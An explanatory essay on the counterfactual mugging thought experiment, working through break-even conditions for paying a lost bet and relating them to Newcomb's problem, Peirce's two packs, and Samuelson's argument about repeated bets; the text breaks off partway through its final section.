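# Paying a Lost Bet Because You Welcome Such Bets: The Argument from Reflective Self-Consistency

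## The bet and the question it raises

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In it, an agent has already lost a bet and must decide whether to pay. Nobody can force it to pay, and it gains nothing by paying. But agents who pay make a good deal of money from bets like this on average, while agents who refuse make none. Decision theorists disagree about whether paying is rational.

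Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave the bet its name and its usual numbers. You meet Omega, a being that never lies and can work out what you would do even in situations you never reach. Omega says that it has just tossed a fair coin, and asks you for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who hands over the $100 on tails. You are free to keep your money, and your choice will change nothing else. In this report, Omega is the predictor, an agent that hands over the $100 is a payer, and an agent that keeps it is a refuser.

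Most of Nesov's conditions remove an easy reason for paying or refusing. You know the predictor is honest, so you can't refuse on the grounds that it might be lying. The deal is unique and you never meet the predictor again, so you have no reason to pay in the hope of better treatment later. You also hear of the game only when you hear the result, so you had no chance to commit yourself to paying. Nesov's example of such a commitment is a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse the predictor its $100. Without one, whether you pay depends only on what Nesov calls "your ritual of cognition".

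Nesov also rules out another reason for paying. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. If the coin were quantum, someone very much like you would collect $10,000 in another branch, and your $100 would seem to buy a real person's gain. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so almost nobody receives the $10,000, and that you don't care about the few exceptions.

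### Two sums

The expected value of a gamble is what you get by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It is also roughly what the gamble would pay per round, on average, over a very long run of rounds. (Dollars here stand in for whatever the agent cares about, so an extra $100 is worth the same to it whether it is rich or poor.)

Before the toss, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. A payer gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so its expected value is

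0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A refuser gains nothing on heads, because the predictor foresees the refusal, and it loses nothing on tails. Its expected value is $0.

| | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss | Value once the coin shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payer | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuser | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column shows your actual position, in which you know the coin came up tails. If you revise your probabilities in the usual way, which decision theorists call updating, the probability of heads drops from 0.5 to 0 and the probability of tails rises to 1. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

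Both calculations are correct. If p is the probability of heads, being a payer is worth $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is $4,950 when p = 0.5 and −$100 when p = 0. The disagreement is about which p should guide the choice, and arithmetic can't settle that.

The first sum is correct only if the predictor fixed the terms of the bet without knowing how the coin would fall. If the predictor also foresees the coin flip and approaches people only when the coin will land tails, then every payer it meets hands over $100, no one collects $10,000, and being a payer has an expected value of −$100 from the start. The bet is worth $4,950 in advance only if the predictor is just as ready to play when the coin will land heads.

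### Acts and policies

An act is something done on a single occasion, such as handing over this $100 now. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do for each thing one might observe. Someone with a policy of paying on tails has that policy even if the coin lands heads and they never have to pay.

With an ordinary bet the distinction makes no difference. Suppose you act after seeing how a coin lands, and your winnings on each side depend only on what you do on that side. The expected value of a policy is then half the value of its act on heads plus half the value of its act on tails. You can maximise each half separately, so the best policy combines the best act for heads with the best act for tails.

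That separation fails in the counterfactual mugging. On heads you make no choice. The predictor rewards you or doesn't according to what you would have done on tails, so your payoff in both cases depends on your choice on tails. Refusing to pay is the best act if you consider tails alone, because you keep $100, but a policy of refusing gets you $0 on heads, while a policy of paying gets you $10,000. A policy can therefore be better even though the act it requires is worse when the time comes to do it.

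Some decision theorists conclude that agents should choose policies and then carry them out. Wei Dai proposed such a rule in 2009, called updateless decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the policy with the best expected value on the probabilities it held before making the observation, and so it pays when it loses the bet.

### Why causal and evidential decision theorists refuse

The two best-known theories of rational choice both evaluate acts. Causal decision theory ranks an act by the outcomes it would cause, holding fixed everything it cannot influence. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good an outcome you should expect on learning that you have done it, whether or not the act causes that outcome.

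The standard case for telling them apart is Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the contents are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, since doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidential decision theorists tend to end up far richer, but he argues that this does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not carry over to other problems.

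It does not carry over to the counterfactual mugging, where both kinds of theorist refuse to pay. The causal theorist refuses because paying would only lose $100. It cannot change how the coin fell or bring about a payment that the predictor would make only on heads.

In evidential terms, learning that you pay is good news, because it shows that you are the kind of agent who would have received $10,000 on heads. But you have already updated on tails, so heads now has a probability of zero and the $10,000 adds nothing to the value of paying. In Newcomb's problem, your act is evidence about the contents of a closed box, which you still don't know, whereas here it is evidence about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and you know it didn't.

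So someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can't simply apply the same reasoning here. The encyclopedia entry on the bet at LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted it, helps to explain why. According to the entry, choosing the way the predictor rewards in Newcomb's problem leaves you better off in the situation you are in, whereas in the counterfactual mugging you pay and the benefit goes to another possible self, the one who saw heads. The entry also describes general agreement that, if you have the chance before the toss, you should bind yourself to pay, so the dispute is only about the agent who did not.

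### Where the case came from

Several people independently came up with bets like this. The earliest discussed here is Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real* (2006), which makes both boxes transparent, so you see whether the million is there before you choose. As Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the variant in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the large box holds the million only if the predictor expects you to leave the $1,000 whether you see the large box full or empty, and the predictor errs 1% of the time.

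An agent that leaves the $1,000 in either case receives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Because of the error rate, it sometimes finds the large box empty and walks away with nothing, which looks absurd. But an agent that takes the large box alone when it is full and takes the $1,000 when it is empty finds the box empty 99 times in 100, and averages only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. This has the same structure as Nesov's bet, because the policy with the much higher average payoff, judged in advance, includes an act that gains you nothing and costs you $1,000 once you can see the empty box.

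Drescher later compared the two cases in comments on the forum. He wrote that both he and Nesov argue for giving up a smaller sum for the sake of a larger one that the agent would have received if a random event had gone differently, even though the agent knows it didn't. Both use the probabilities from before the event. He thought Nesov's version was better because it needs one simulation of the agent, while his needs two (one facing a full box and one facing an empty box), and because the agent learns directly how the coin landed instead of having to deduce it.

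His case depends on both simulations. *Good and Real* also contains a simpler transparent-box problem in which the predictor simulates only what you would do on seeing the million. In that problem, what you would do on seeing an empty box has no effect on whether the predictor fills it, so if you find it empty, you can take the $1,000 without having hurt your chances of getting the million. Leaving the $1,000 behind becomes part of a profitable policy only when the predictor also takes into account your response to the empty box.

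Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, proposed a simpler case. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007, and a reader later quoted his report in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. He can choose whether to give a beggar a penny. A god gives him a gold coin, provided he would have given a penny had he met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed planning all your future choices to maximise expected utility as you see it now, and then sticking to the plan. A traveller who follows this rule gives the beggar the penny, so long as gods are reasonably common on the road.

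Easwaran found this odd, since a purely self-interested traveller looking at a beggar seems to have no reason to give anything away. But he also relayed Korff's reply that if this were the only way for people to get food, they would notice that generous people were doing well, and generosity would spread.

Korff's traveller has one of these encounters every day, so the repeated form of the bet was in the original story and predates Nesov's one-off version. The god goes by what the traveller would have done today, not by whether the traveller gave a penny yesterday. Giving a penny to today's beggar therefore does not earn tomorrow's gold coin, at least as Easwaran tells the story. Generous people do well because they are generous every day, including the days when they meet a god and have nothing to give.

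Nesov published his version in March 2009. That July, Yudkowsky restated it in a list of problems for which he had no general theory. In his version, the predictor asks for $1,000, the reward is $1 million, and the losing side is heads, the reverse of Nesov's. Before the toss, being a payer at those stakes is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Yudkowsky's wording also satisfies the assumption about timing, since his predictor says that it decided on the terms before it flipped the coin. He at first credited the problem to Drescher, then added a correction saying that Nesov had invented this formulation independently.

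According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has also argued that most people say they would pay once they imagine the predictor as a regular part of their surroundings that makes such offers all the time. That seems right as a description of how people react, and the expected winnings explain why. Someone who expects many offers and pays whenever the coin goes against them can expect to gain an average of $4,950 per offer at Nesov's stakes, so they have good reason to welcome the predictor. Someone who refuses to pay gains nothing from the offers and has no reason to care whether it appears.

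But the agent in Nesov's version is only ever offered one bet, and it has lost. Even Korff's traveller gets nothing from today's beggar in return for today's penny. Granted that bets of this kind are well worth having for those who pay, does that give an agent any reason to pay when it has just lost one?

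## When paying breaks even over repeated coin flips

Payers do well out of Nesov's bet partly because the coin is fair and the reward is a hundred times the payment. If the terms were poor enough, paying would be a bad policy even before the toss, and an agent would have no reason to welcome the offers. How good the terms have to be depends on whether the agent has already lost, because an agent that has lost must weigh a certain payment now against rewards that may never come.

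Call the payment c, the reward r and the chance of heads p. A payer receives r with probability p and hands over c with probability 1 − p, so from each offer it expects

pr − (1 − p)c.

A refuser's expected gain is zero, so paying breaks even when this sum is also zero, at p = c/(r + c). If the coin is fair, paying breaks even when r = c and is profitable on average when the reward is bigger than the payment. With Nesov's stakes, the break-even chance of heads is 100/10,100, or 1 in 101, so a payer would still come out ahead on average if the coin landed tails 98% of the time.

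### A run of offers

Say the predictor makes n offers, each with a fresh toss of a fair coin, and k of the tosses land heads. At Nesov's stakes a payer's total is

$10,000 × k − $100 × (n − k) = $10,100 × k − $100 × n.

With no heads, the payer is down $100 for every offer. A single head puts it ahead if there have been at most 100 offers. At 101 offers, one head leaves it even, because the $10,000 it won on that toss offsets the $100 it paid on each of the other 100.

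A refuser stays at zero throughout. For any number of offers n up to 100, a payer falls behind the refuser only if every toss lands tails, which has probability 1 in 2^n. That is 1 in 2 after one offer, 1 in 128 after seven and 1 in 1,024 after ten. The payer's expected winnings after ten offers are $49,500. From the 102nd offer on, one head no longer covers the payer's losses, but the chance of getting at most one head in 102 tosses is about 2 in 10^29.

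These odds depend heavily on the size of the reward. Suppose the payment is still $100 but the reward is only $200. Paying still gains an average of $50 per offer, but the payer is now behind whenever fewer than a third of the tosses have landed heads. After ten offers, that means three heads or fewer, which happens 176 times in 1,024, or about 17% of the time. More offers would lower that probability, but a payer can still be behind for a good while on a bet well worth taking.

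### After a loss

These sums describe a payer's prospects before the coin falls. Once it lands tails, paying is certain to cost $100.

One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* compared resolving to pay before meeting the predictor with doing so after losing the coin flip. If you resolve today to pay any such predictor, the resolution costs you nothing until you meet one, so it is worth having however unlikely the meeting is. Once the predictor is in front of you and the coin shows tails, the same resolution costs $100 immediately. The commenter would then pay only if the chance of another such offer were above 2%, which is $100 divided by $4,950, the average value of one further offer to a payer.

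That sum allows for a single further offer. To cover a longer run, suppose that after each offer another one follows with probability d, and that a single refusal forfeits all later rewards. The expected number of further offers is d + d² + d³ + ..., which adds up to d/(1 − d). With a fair coin, each is worth (r − c)/2 to a payer. An agent that has just lost should therefore pay if

d/(1 − d) × (r − c)/2 ≥ c.

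Multiplying both sides by 2(1 − d) and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ 2c/(r + c).

At Nesov's stakes, paying breaks even when the chance of another offer is 200/10,100, or about 2%. That chance must be at least one half if the reward is three times the payment, and at least two thirds if the reward is twice the payment. When the reward equals the payment, later offers are worth nothing on average, so the threshold is 1 and paying can't be justified in any run that might end.

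At Nesov's stakes, it hardly matters whether the agent expects one more offer or many, because a single win repays a hundred losses. At lower stakes it matters a great deal. With r = 3c, one further offer is worth exactly c, so paying breaks even only if that offer is certain. With r = 2c, one further offer is worth half of c, so even a guaranteed offer is not enough. In a longer run, a two-thirds chance of another offer each time is enough, because the expected number of further offers is then two, which together are worth c.

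For a coin with any chance p of heads, the same steps give pd ≥ c/(r + c). The left side is the chance that another offer comes and the coin lands heads. It must reach the same threshold that the chance of heads alone had to reach before the first toss, because an agent exactly at break-even today would also be exactly at break-even after any later loss. A later loss therefore doesn't change the value of carrying on, so the chance of winning the next toss has to justify today's payment.

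With a fixed d, you never know that an offer is your last. Two other commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* argued about what happens if d isn't fixed. One pointed out that everybody eventually gets close to death, when the chance of another offer is too small to justify paying. The predictor foresees that you will refuse at that point, so it wouldn't reward you there even on heads. At the offer before, you therefore have no later rewards to protect, so you refuse there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier offer. The other commenter replied that he wouldn't trust himself to estimate the odds of another offer accurately, so this reasoning wouldn't stop him from paying.

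His reply works only for an agent whose estimate never drops below the threshold. It doesn't help an agent that knows there will be exactly 20 offers. If that agent considers only what it can still gain each time, it refuses every offer and collects nothing, while an agent that always pays expects 20 × $4,950 = $99,000. The predictor's foresight causes this problem. Someone who couldn't predict, and simply rewarded people who had never refused to pay, would be well worth paying at the nineteenth offer, since $100 would buy an even chance of $10,000 at the twentieth.

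### If each prediction is made afresh

The 2% threshold holds only if your choice today determines your later rewards. Nesov's bet doesn't include that condition. If his predictor offered the bet again, it could make a new prediction without considering whether you paid last time.

Another comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* objects to paying for the sake of later offers. The objection is that predictors of this kind don't look at your past decisions or punish you by withholding the deal, so your success in later rounds depends on what you do in those rounds. You can therefore refuse now and cooperate from the next round on.

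Suppose that exactly one more offer is certain to come, and that you will be a payer when it does. You expect −$100 + $4,950 = $4,850 if you pay now and $4,950 if you refuse. A hundred further offers would add the same $495,000 to both totals, so the first $100 is a pure loss however long the run is, and you have no reason to pay today even if d = 1. Similarly, Korff's traveller can turn away today's beggar and still get his gold coin tomorrow, provided that tomorrow he really is someone who would give a beggar a penny.

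But if the next toss also lands tails, it will again look $100 better to refuse and start paying on the toss after that. An agent that follows this advice every time never pays, so an accurate predictor never rewards it.

Another commenter took that as a reason to pay now. Whatever process leads you to refuse in this round will very probably lead you to refuse in later rounds too, leaving you with about $0. If it leads you to pay, you can expect about $4,950 for each round still to come. Suppose you expect N later offers, and you estimate your chance of paying at each one as a if you pay today and b if you refuse today. Paying today then goes along with an extra (a − b) × N × $4,950 in expected winnings, which covers the $100 cost once (a − b) × N exceeds about 2%. With ten offers to come, paying today would have to raise your estimated chance of paying at each one by only about a fifth of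 a percentage point.

This reasoning is evidential. Paying today is a sign that you will pay later, but it may not cause you to, and a causal decision theorist would give the sign no weight. The commenter suggested that people pay if they are more confident in predicting their later acts from their present ones than in the reasoning that tells them to refuse. He didn't present the argument as conclusive. Someone replied that this is a self-deception technique, because it makes your future self believe it wants to do something it doesn't. The argument also requires later offers, and the agent in Nesov's version gets none (N = 0), so paying just loses $100.

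### Predictors that make mistakes

Nesov's predictor is never wrong, but paying doesn't need anything like that degree of accuracy to be the better policy. Let q be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whether you are a payer or a refuser. With a fair coin, a payer expects ½qr − ½c. A refuser now has a chance of a reward too, because the predictor sometimes mistakes it for a payer, so it expects ½(1 − q)r. Paying is better when

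q > ½(1 + c/r).

At Nesov's stakes, paying breaks even when the predictor is 50.5% accurate, barely better than guessing. The same figure came up in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, for a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box gets you 100 units of value and taking both gets you an extra 1. The two problems share a formula because the coin in Nesov's bet halves both the expected payment and the expected reward, so it doesn't affect which is larger. When the reward r is smaller relative to the payment c, the predictor has to be more accurate to break even, 66.7% if r = 3c and 75% if r = 2c.

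A predictor can be right more than 50.5% of the time and still give people no reason to pay. Another commenter considered trying the bet on friends, though he never did, and guessed that 59% of them would pay. Suppose his guess was right and he predicted that every friend would pay. He would be right 59% of the time, but a payer would expect $4,950 from the bet and a refuser $5,000, since he would reward both on heads and only the payer would lose anything on tails.

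Paying does better than refusing only if the predictor's success rate with payers and its success rate with refusers add up to more than 1 + c/r, or 1.01 at Nesov's stakes. A predictor that takes everyone for a payer has rates of 1 and 0, which add up to just less than the required 1.01. A good track record is therefore not enough by itself, because the prediction also has to vary with the choice. Someone else in the thread observed that a predictor that went only by what you had posted on the forum a month earlier would treat you the same way whatever you did now.

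The being might also be lying. One participant in *Counterfactual Mugging* compared the expected reward of $5,000 with the expected cost of $50 and concluded that you should be a payer if there is at least a 1% chance that the predictor is both accurate and honest. That assumes a fraud would toss a coin and ask for money only half the time. If a fraud asks every time, a payer loses $100 at each meeting and the threshold rises to 100/5,050, or about 2%. Both thresholds are low, and a larger reward would lower them further, but the same participant saw that a larger promise shouldn't make much difference, because someone who invents a reward of $10,000 can just as easily invent one of $1 million.

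### A rival that rewards refusers

The policy of paying can also lose if another predictor rewards refusal. A commenter called Caspian imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which is as honest and accurate as the first. No-mega never asks you for anything. It works out what you would have done if the original predictor had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

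Caspian then put both beings in a box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability s, and otherwise the original predictor comes out and plays its usual game with a fair coin. A payer expects (1 − s) × $4,950 and a refuser expects s × $10,000, so paying becomes the worse policy once s exceeds 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. For a reward r and a payment c, the threshold is (r − c)/(3r − c). It stays below one third however large the reward, because No-mega pays refusers every time it appears, whereas the original predictor rewards payers only on heads.

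One reply in *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the limit as 9/29, or about 31%. It uses the same method, but with a reward of 10 and a payment of 1, which amounts to a payment of $1,000.

If the two beings were equally likely to come out of the box, a refuser would expect $5,000 and a payer only $2,475. So anyone who thinks No-mega is just as likely to turn up has a real reason to hesitate before adopting a policy of paying. But it would be odd to consider only No-mega. Another commenter pointed out that you could equally well imagine a third being that rewards only payers. If this being offers the same $10,000 and is as likely to exist as No-mega, the two cancel out, and the original bet again favours paying.

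Yudkowsky answered that it depends on which question No-mega asks. If he had never heard of No-mega, he would pay, and No-mega would give him nothing. He would get the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega. Nesov's own bet avoids the difficulty because you learn which being you are dealing with, and the story includes no rival.

Leaving fraud aside, all the thresholds so far depend only on the ratio of the reward to the payment. The table gives them for several ratios, including the thousand to one that Yudkowsky used in *Timeless Decision Theory*. All the thresholds except those in the first column of percentages assume a fair coin.

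| Reward ÷ payment | Chance of heads needed before the toss | Chance of another offer needed after a loss, if refusing forfeits later rewards | Accuracy needed | Chance of No-mega at which paying stops being better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (Yudkowsky) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50.05% | 33.3% |
| 100 (Nesov) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 66.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 75% | 20% |
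| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

### When money matters less the more you have

These sums treat every dollar as equally valuable. Most people don't value money that way, and one commenter gave diminishing returns as his reason for keeping the $100.

A common way to model this is logarithmic utility, where every doubling of your wealth raises your utility by the same amount and every halving lowers it by that same amount. Suppose you have $200 and stand to lose $100 on tails. That loss would halve your wealth, so to break even you need a reward on heads that doubles it, which is $200. An agent that valued every dollar equally would break even with a reward of $100.

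If your wealth is w, a fair coin flip breaks even when (w + r)(w − c) = w², which gives r = wc/(w − c). The amount by which r must exceed c shrinks quickly as wealth grows. Someone with $1,000 needs a reward of about $111 to risk $100, and someone with $10,000 needs about $101. At Nesov's stakes, diminishing returns of this kind justify refusing only if you own less than about $101.01, so that losing $100 would leave you with about $1 or less.

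### The same regret at worse stakes

One argument for paying appeals to regret. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and the predictor tells you it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay $100 on tails. You would wish you had been a payer. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the argument goes, you should want to be a payer, and so you should pay when asked.

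A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* tested this by swapping the sums. The coin lands heads, and the predictor tells you that it would have given you $100 if you were someone who would pay $10,000 on tails. Again you would wish you had been a payer, because you would be $100 richer. But at even odds, being a payer is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, so nobody who valued money in the ordinary way would accept the bet in advance.

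The reply was that it depends on how often each side comes up. If the chance of being asked for the $10,000 is only one in a billion, and the predictor otherwise gives $100 to anyone who would have paid, a payer can expect to gain $100 less about a thousandth of a cent, so being a payer is plainly a good policy. With these sums, the bet breaks even when the chance of the large loss is 1 in 101. This is also the break-even chance of heads in Nesov's version, where the $10,000 is won and the $100 is lost.

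The refuser who misses out on $100 has the same regret whether the chance of the large loss was one in two or one in a billion, so you can judge the bet only by its stakes and frequencies, not by that regret. A payer's regret is no better a guide. When the chance of the large loss is one in a billion, the policy of paying is well worth having, but a payer who does lose has to hand over $10,000 and will probably wish they had been a refuser.

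## Why a good average should matter to a single bet

Agents who pay gain an average of $4,950 per offer at Nesov's stakes, but that average is taken over many offers, and Nesov's agent gets only one. Why should someone who will make a choice only once care how such choices turn out on average? The same question arises for ordinary bets that nobody has lost yet.

### Peirce's two packs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), treated probability as a kind of frequency. On his view, an inference has a probability of 75% if inferences of that kind lead to the truth three times out of four in the long run. A single inference is either right or wrong, so Peirce thought probability had no meaning for a single case considered by itself.

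Peirce then described a case that seems to refute him. A man must draw one card from either of two packs, one with 25 red cards and one black, the other with 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery, so he will never face the choice again. Peirce agreed that it would be folly to deny that the man should draw from the mostly red pack, which gives him a 25 in 26 chance of happiness, or about 96%. But if the 96% only describes a long series of draws, it is hard to see why it should matter to a man who draws once.

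A long life full of risky choices doesn't remove the difficulty. Everyone makes a finite number of such choices, so nobody can be certain their results will match the odds. Peirce thought this differed from the single draw only in degree. Living forever wouldn't help either, because a gambler who plays long enough eventually has a run of losses that takes everything he has. Peirce thought the same was true of insurance companies.

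Peirce answered that a logical person's interests can't stop at their own fate. They must extend to a community that has no fixed end and includes every being we could ever have intellectual dealings with. If a million people face the two packs and all draw from the mostly red one, about 960,000 of them will be happy. Someone who cares about all of them equally therefore has a reason to choose that pack. Peirce didn't require everyone to be so generous. A selfish man can recognise that a person with these wider interests would choose the mostly red pack, and copy that choice.

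A century later, Hilary Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, found this hard to believe. (The same discussion concludes his 1987 book *The Many Faces of Realism*.) Putnam's packs have 25 cards instead of 26, and he suggests that readers troubled by eternity imagine an easy death and a hard one instead. He agrees with Peirce that you can't answer the man by telling him how often he would succeed over many draws. Nor can you tell him that he will probably succeed this time, because he is asking why he should go by what is probable.

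But Putnam says that if he were facing torture, he would choose the better pack mainly to avoid being tortured himself, not for the good of humanity. He also points out that if long-run success were our only reason to follow the probabilities, that reason would weaken sharply as we got older and had fewer bets left to make. He concludes that we have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which we can't derive from the long run or from concern for others. He borrows Wittgenstein's phrase "my spade is turned" to say that he can't justify this obligation any further.

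Putnam seems right about Peirce. A completely selfish man has a good reason to draw from the mostly red pack, and that reason shouldn't depend on his caring about other people. But Putnam's own answer would not help Nesov's agent justify paying. Putnam says we are obliged to act on the probabilities, and once the coin has landed tails, the agent is certain that paying will cost $100 and gain nothing. For Putnam's principle to provide a reason to pay, you would have to show that the agent should still use the probabilities from before the toss.

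### One bet among many different ones

Philosophers still defend expected value by appealing to the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists long-run arguments as one of two main types of argument for maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The other type relies on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules chooses as if maximising expected utility.

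The usual long-run argument imagines someone who faces the same decision many times. By the law of large numbers, their average result will probably be close to the expected value of what they choose. This argument is weak when applied to real life, because people hardly ever face exactly the same decision twice. Wolfgang Schwarz tries to repair it in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* by considering a series of different decisions with independent outcomes. He adds some technical conditions, one of which excludes any decision with far larger stakes than all the others. Over such a series, your total utility is likely to be close to the sum of the expected utilities of your choices, so you will probably do best overall by choosing the option with the highest expected utility each time.

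Even if you will make a bet only once, you have a selfish reason to care about its expected value. The bet is one of many risks you take in your life, and your gains on some will tend to make up for your losses on others.

The argument fails when losing one bet prevents someone from making any more. Schwarz gives the example of someone who starts with £1 and can bet everything they have on each toss of a fair coin. They get back three times their stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet multiplies their expected wealth by 1.5, so someone who values every pound equally should always accept. After ten tosses their expected wealth is about £58, but they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding £59,049 and otherwise have nothing. The argument also fails for Peirce's packs, because eternal misery is so much worse than anything else that could happen to the man that no success elsewhere in his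 life could make up for it.

Another objection, from a commenter on Schwarz's post, is that people care about their total winnings, not their average. Suppose you win or lose $1 on each toss of a fair coin. As the number of tosses grows, your average result per toss gets closer to zero, but your total tends to drift further from it. Schwarz replied that the total is still likely to be close to the expected total, and that exact convergence matters little in a finite life. Even so, confusing the average with the total can make a series of bets look safer than it is.

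### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet at lunch. Each could name a side of a coin, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One of them refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss wasn't enough for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that over a hundred tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead.

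He was right about the odds. Each bet is worth $50 on average, so a hundred are worth $5,000. If he wins k of them, his total is

$200 × k − $100 × (100 − k) = $300 × k − $10,000.

With 33 wins he is $100 down, and with 34 he is $200 up. The chance of 33 wins or fewer in a hundred fair tosses is about 1 in 2,289.

Samuelson objected that the colleague was considering only how likely he was to lose, not how much he could lose. A hundred bets could cost him $10,000 if he lost every one. That is extremely unlikely, but someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh every possible loss by its size as well as its probability.

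Samuelson also showed that it is a mistake to always choose the option more likely to leave you better off. Suppose option X gives you a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, and option Z gives you a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. By this rule, you should prefer X to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Z. But you should also prefer Z to X, because if the two are independent, X is better only when you would win $1 on X and lose $1 on Z, and the chance of that is about 26%. The rule therefore makes your preferences circular. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), Samuelson argued that an investment strategy can be virtually certain to do better in the long run and still not maximise expected utility.

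He thought his colleague really wanted to divide up his risk, and so should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1 instead of a hundred bets of $200 against $100. The table compares the three offers. The standard deviation measures how far the result typically falls from the average.

| | One bet of $200 against $100 | A hundred bets of $200 against $100 | A hundred bets of $2 against $1 |
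| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Chance of losing money overall | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,289 | 1 in 2,289 |
| Largest possible loss | $100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Standard deviation | $150 | $1,500 | $15 |

The small bets have the same expected gain as the single large bet but a tenth of its spread, while the hundred large bets have ten times its spread. Samuelson made the same point about insurers. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles its maximum possible loss, and its owners become safer only if more of them share the risk.

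### The proof and its main assumption

Samuelson also proved that if you would refuse a bet at every level of wealth you might have during a series of such bets, and the bets are independent, you should refuse the series too.

Let u(w) be the utility of having w dollars. Refusing the colleague's bet at wealth w means that

½u(w + 200) + ½u(w − 100) < u(w).

A hundred bets are worse for the colleague than 99, because however much money he has after 99, one more bet would lower his expected utility. For the same reason, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none. So a hundred bets are worse than none.

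The proof is valid, but it requires the colleague to refuse the bet at every level of wealth he could reach along the way, from $9,900 poorer than he is now to $19,800 richer. This is a very strong assumption, because few people's interest in extra money falls off as fast as it implies. If he refuses now, the $100 he might lose must be worth more to him than the next $200 he might gain. If he would also refuse when he was $100 richer, the first extra $100 must be worth more to him than the second and third together. Repeating this step shows that the $100 he might lose now must be worth more than twice as much to him as the second extra $100, three times as much as the third, five times as much as the fourth, and 89 times as much as the tenth.

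Someone whose interest falls off more slowly can consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. Suppose that, measured from his wealth before the first bet, the colleague minds each dollar of overall loss two and a half times as much as he values each dollar of overall gain. A single bet is then worth

½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25,

so he refuses it. Two bets leave him $400 up with probability ¼, $100 up with probability ½ and $200 down with probability ¼. They are worth

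¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

so he accepts them. A hundred bets are worth almost 5,000, because he is so unlikely to end up behind. He doesn't contradict the theorem, since he would happily take a single bet once he was $100 ahead.

Samuelson allowed for this in a footnote, warning that a long series might well be worth accepting if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes and losses didn't become infinitely bad at lower ones. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, later argued that someone can consistently accept a long series of good bets even if they would refuse each one alone. So the colleague may have been rational, although his appeal to the law of averages didn't show that he was.

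The theorem also implies that anyone who is right to accept the hundred bets must be willing to accept a single one at some level of wealth they could reach along the way. Someone who cares only about expected money would accept it at every level. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* makes the comparison with a casino, which wouldn't refuse one $100 bet if it would take a hundred.

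### Three kinds of unprofitable bet

When people say that a bet is unprofitable in a single instance but profitable on average, they could be describing any of three situations.

In the first, the bet is favourable but risky, and nobody knows how it will turn out. Peirce's man hasn't yet drawn a card, and Samuelson's colleague hasn't yet seen the coin. The debate is about how much weight to give their chance of winning when they may not get another. Peirce briefly imagines the man drawing the wrong card, but only to ask what consolation he would have, and by then the man has nothing left to decide.

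In the second, someone has lost one round of a series that will continue. Suppose the colleague takes a hundred bets and loses the first. He has lost $100 whether or not he continues. If he could stop, he would have to decide whether to make the remaining 99 bets, which are still worth $50 each to someone who values every dollar equally. But in a repeated counterfactual mugging, the agent that has lost a round still has its $100 and must decide whether to pay it. If refusing would forfeit later rewards, paying keeps the agent in a profitable series and can be worthwhile.

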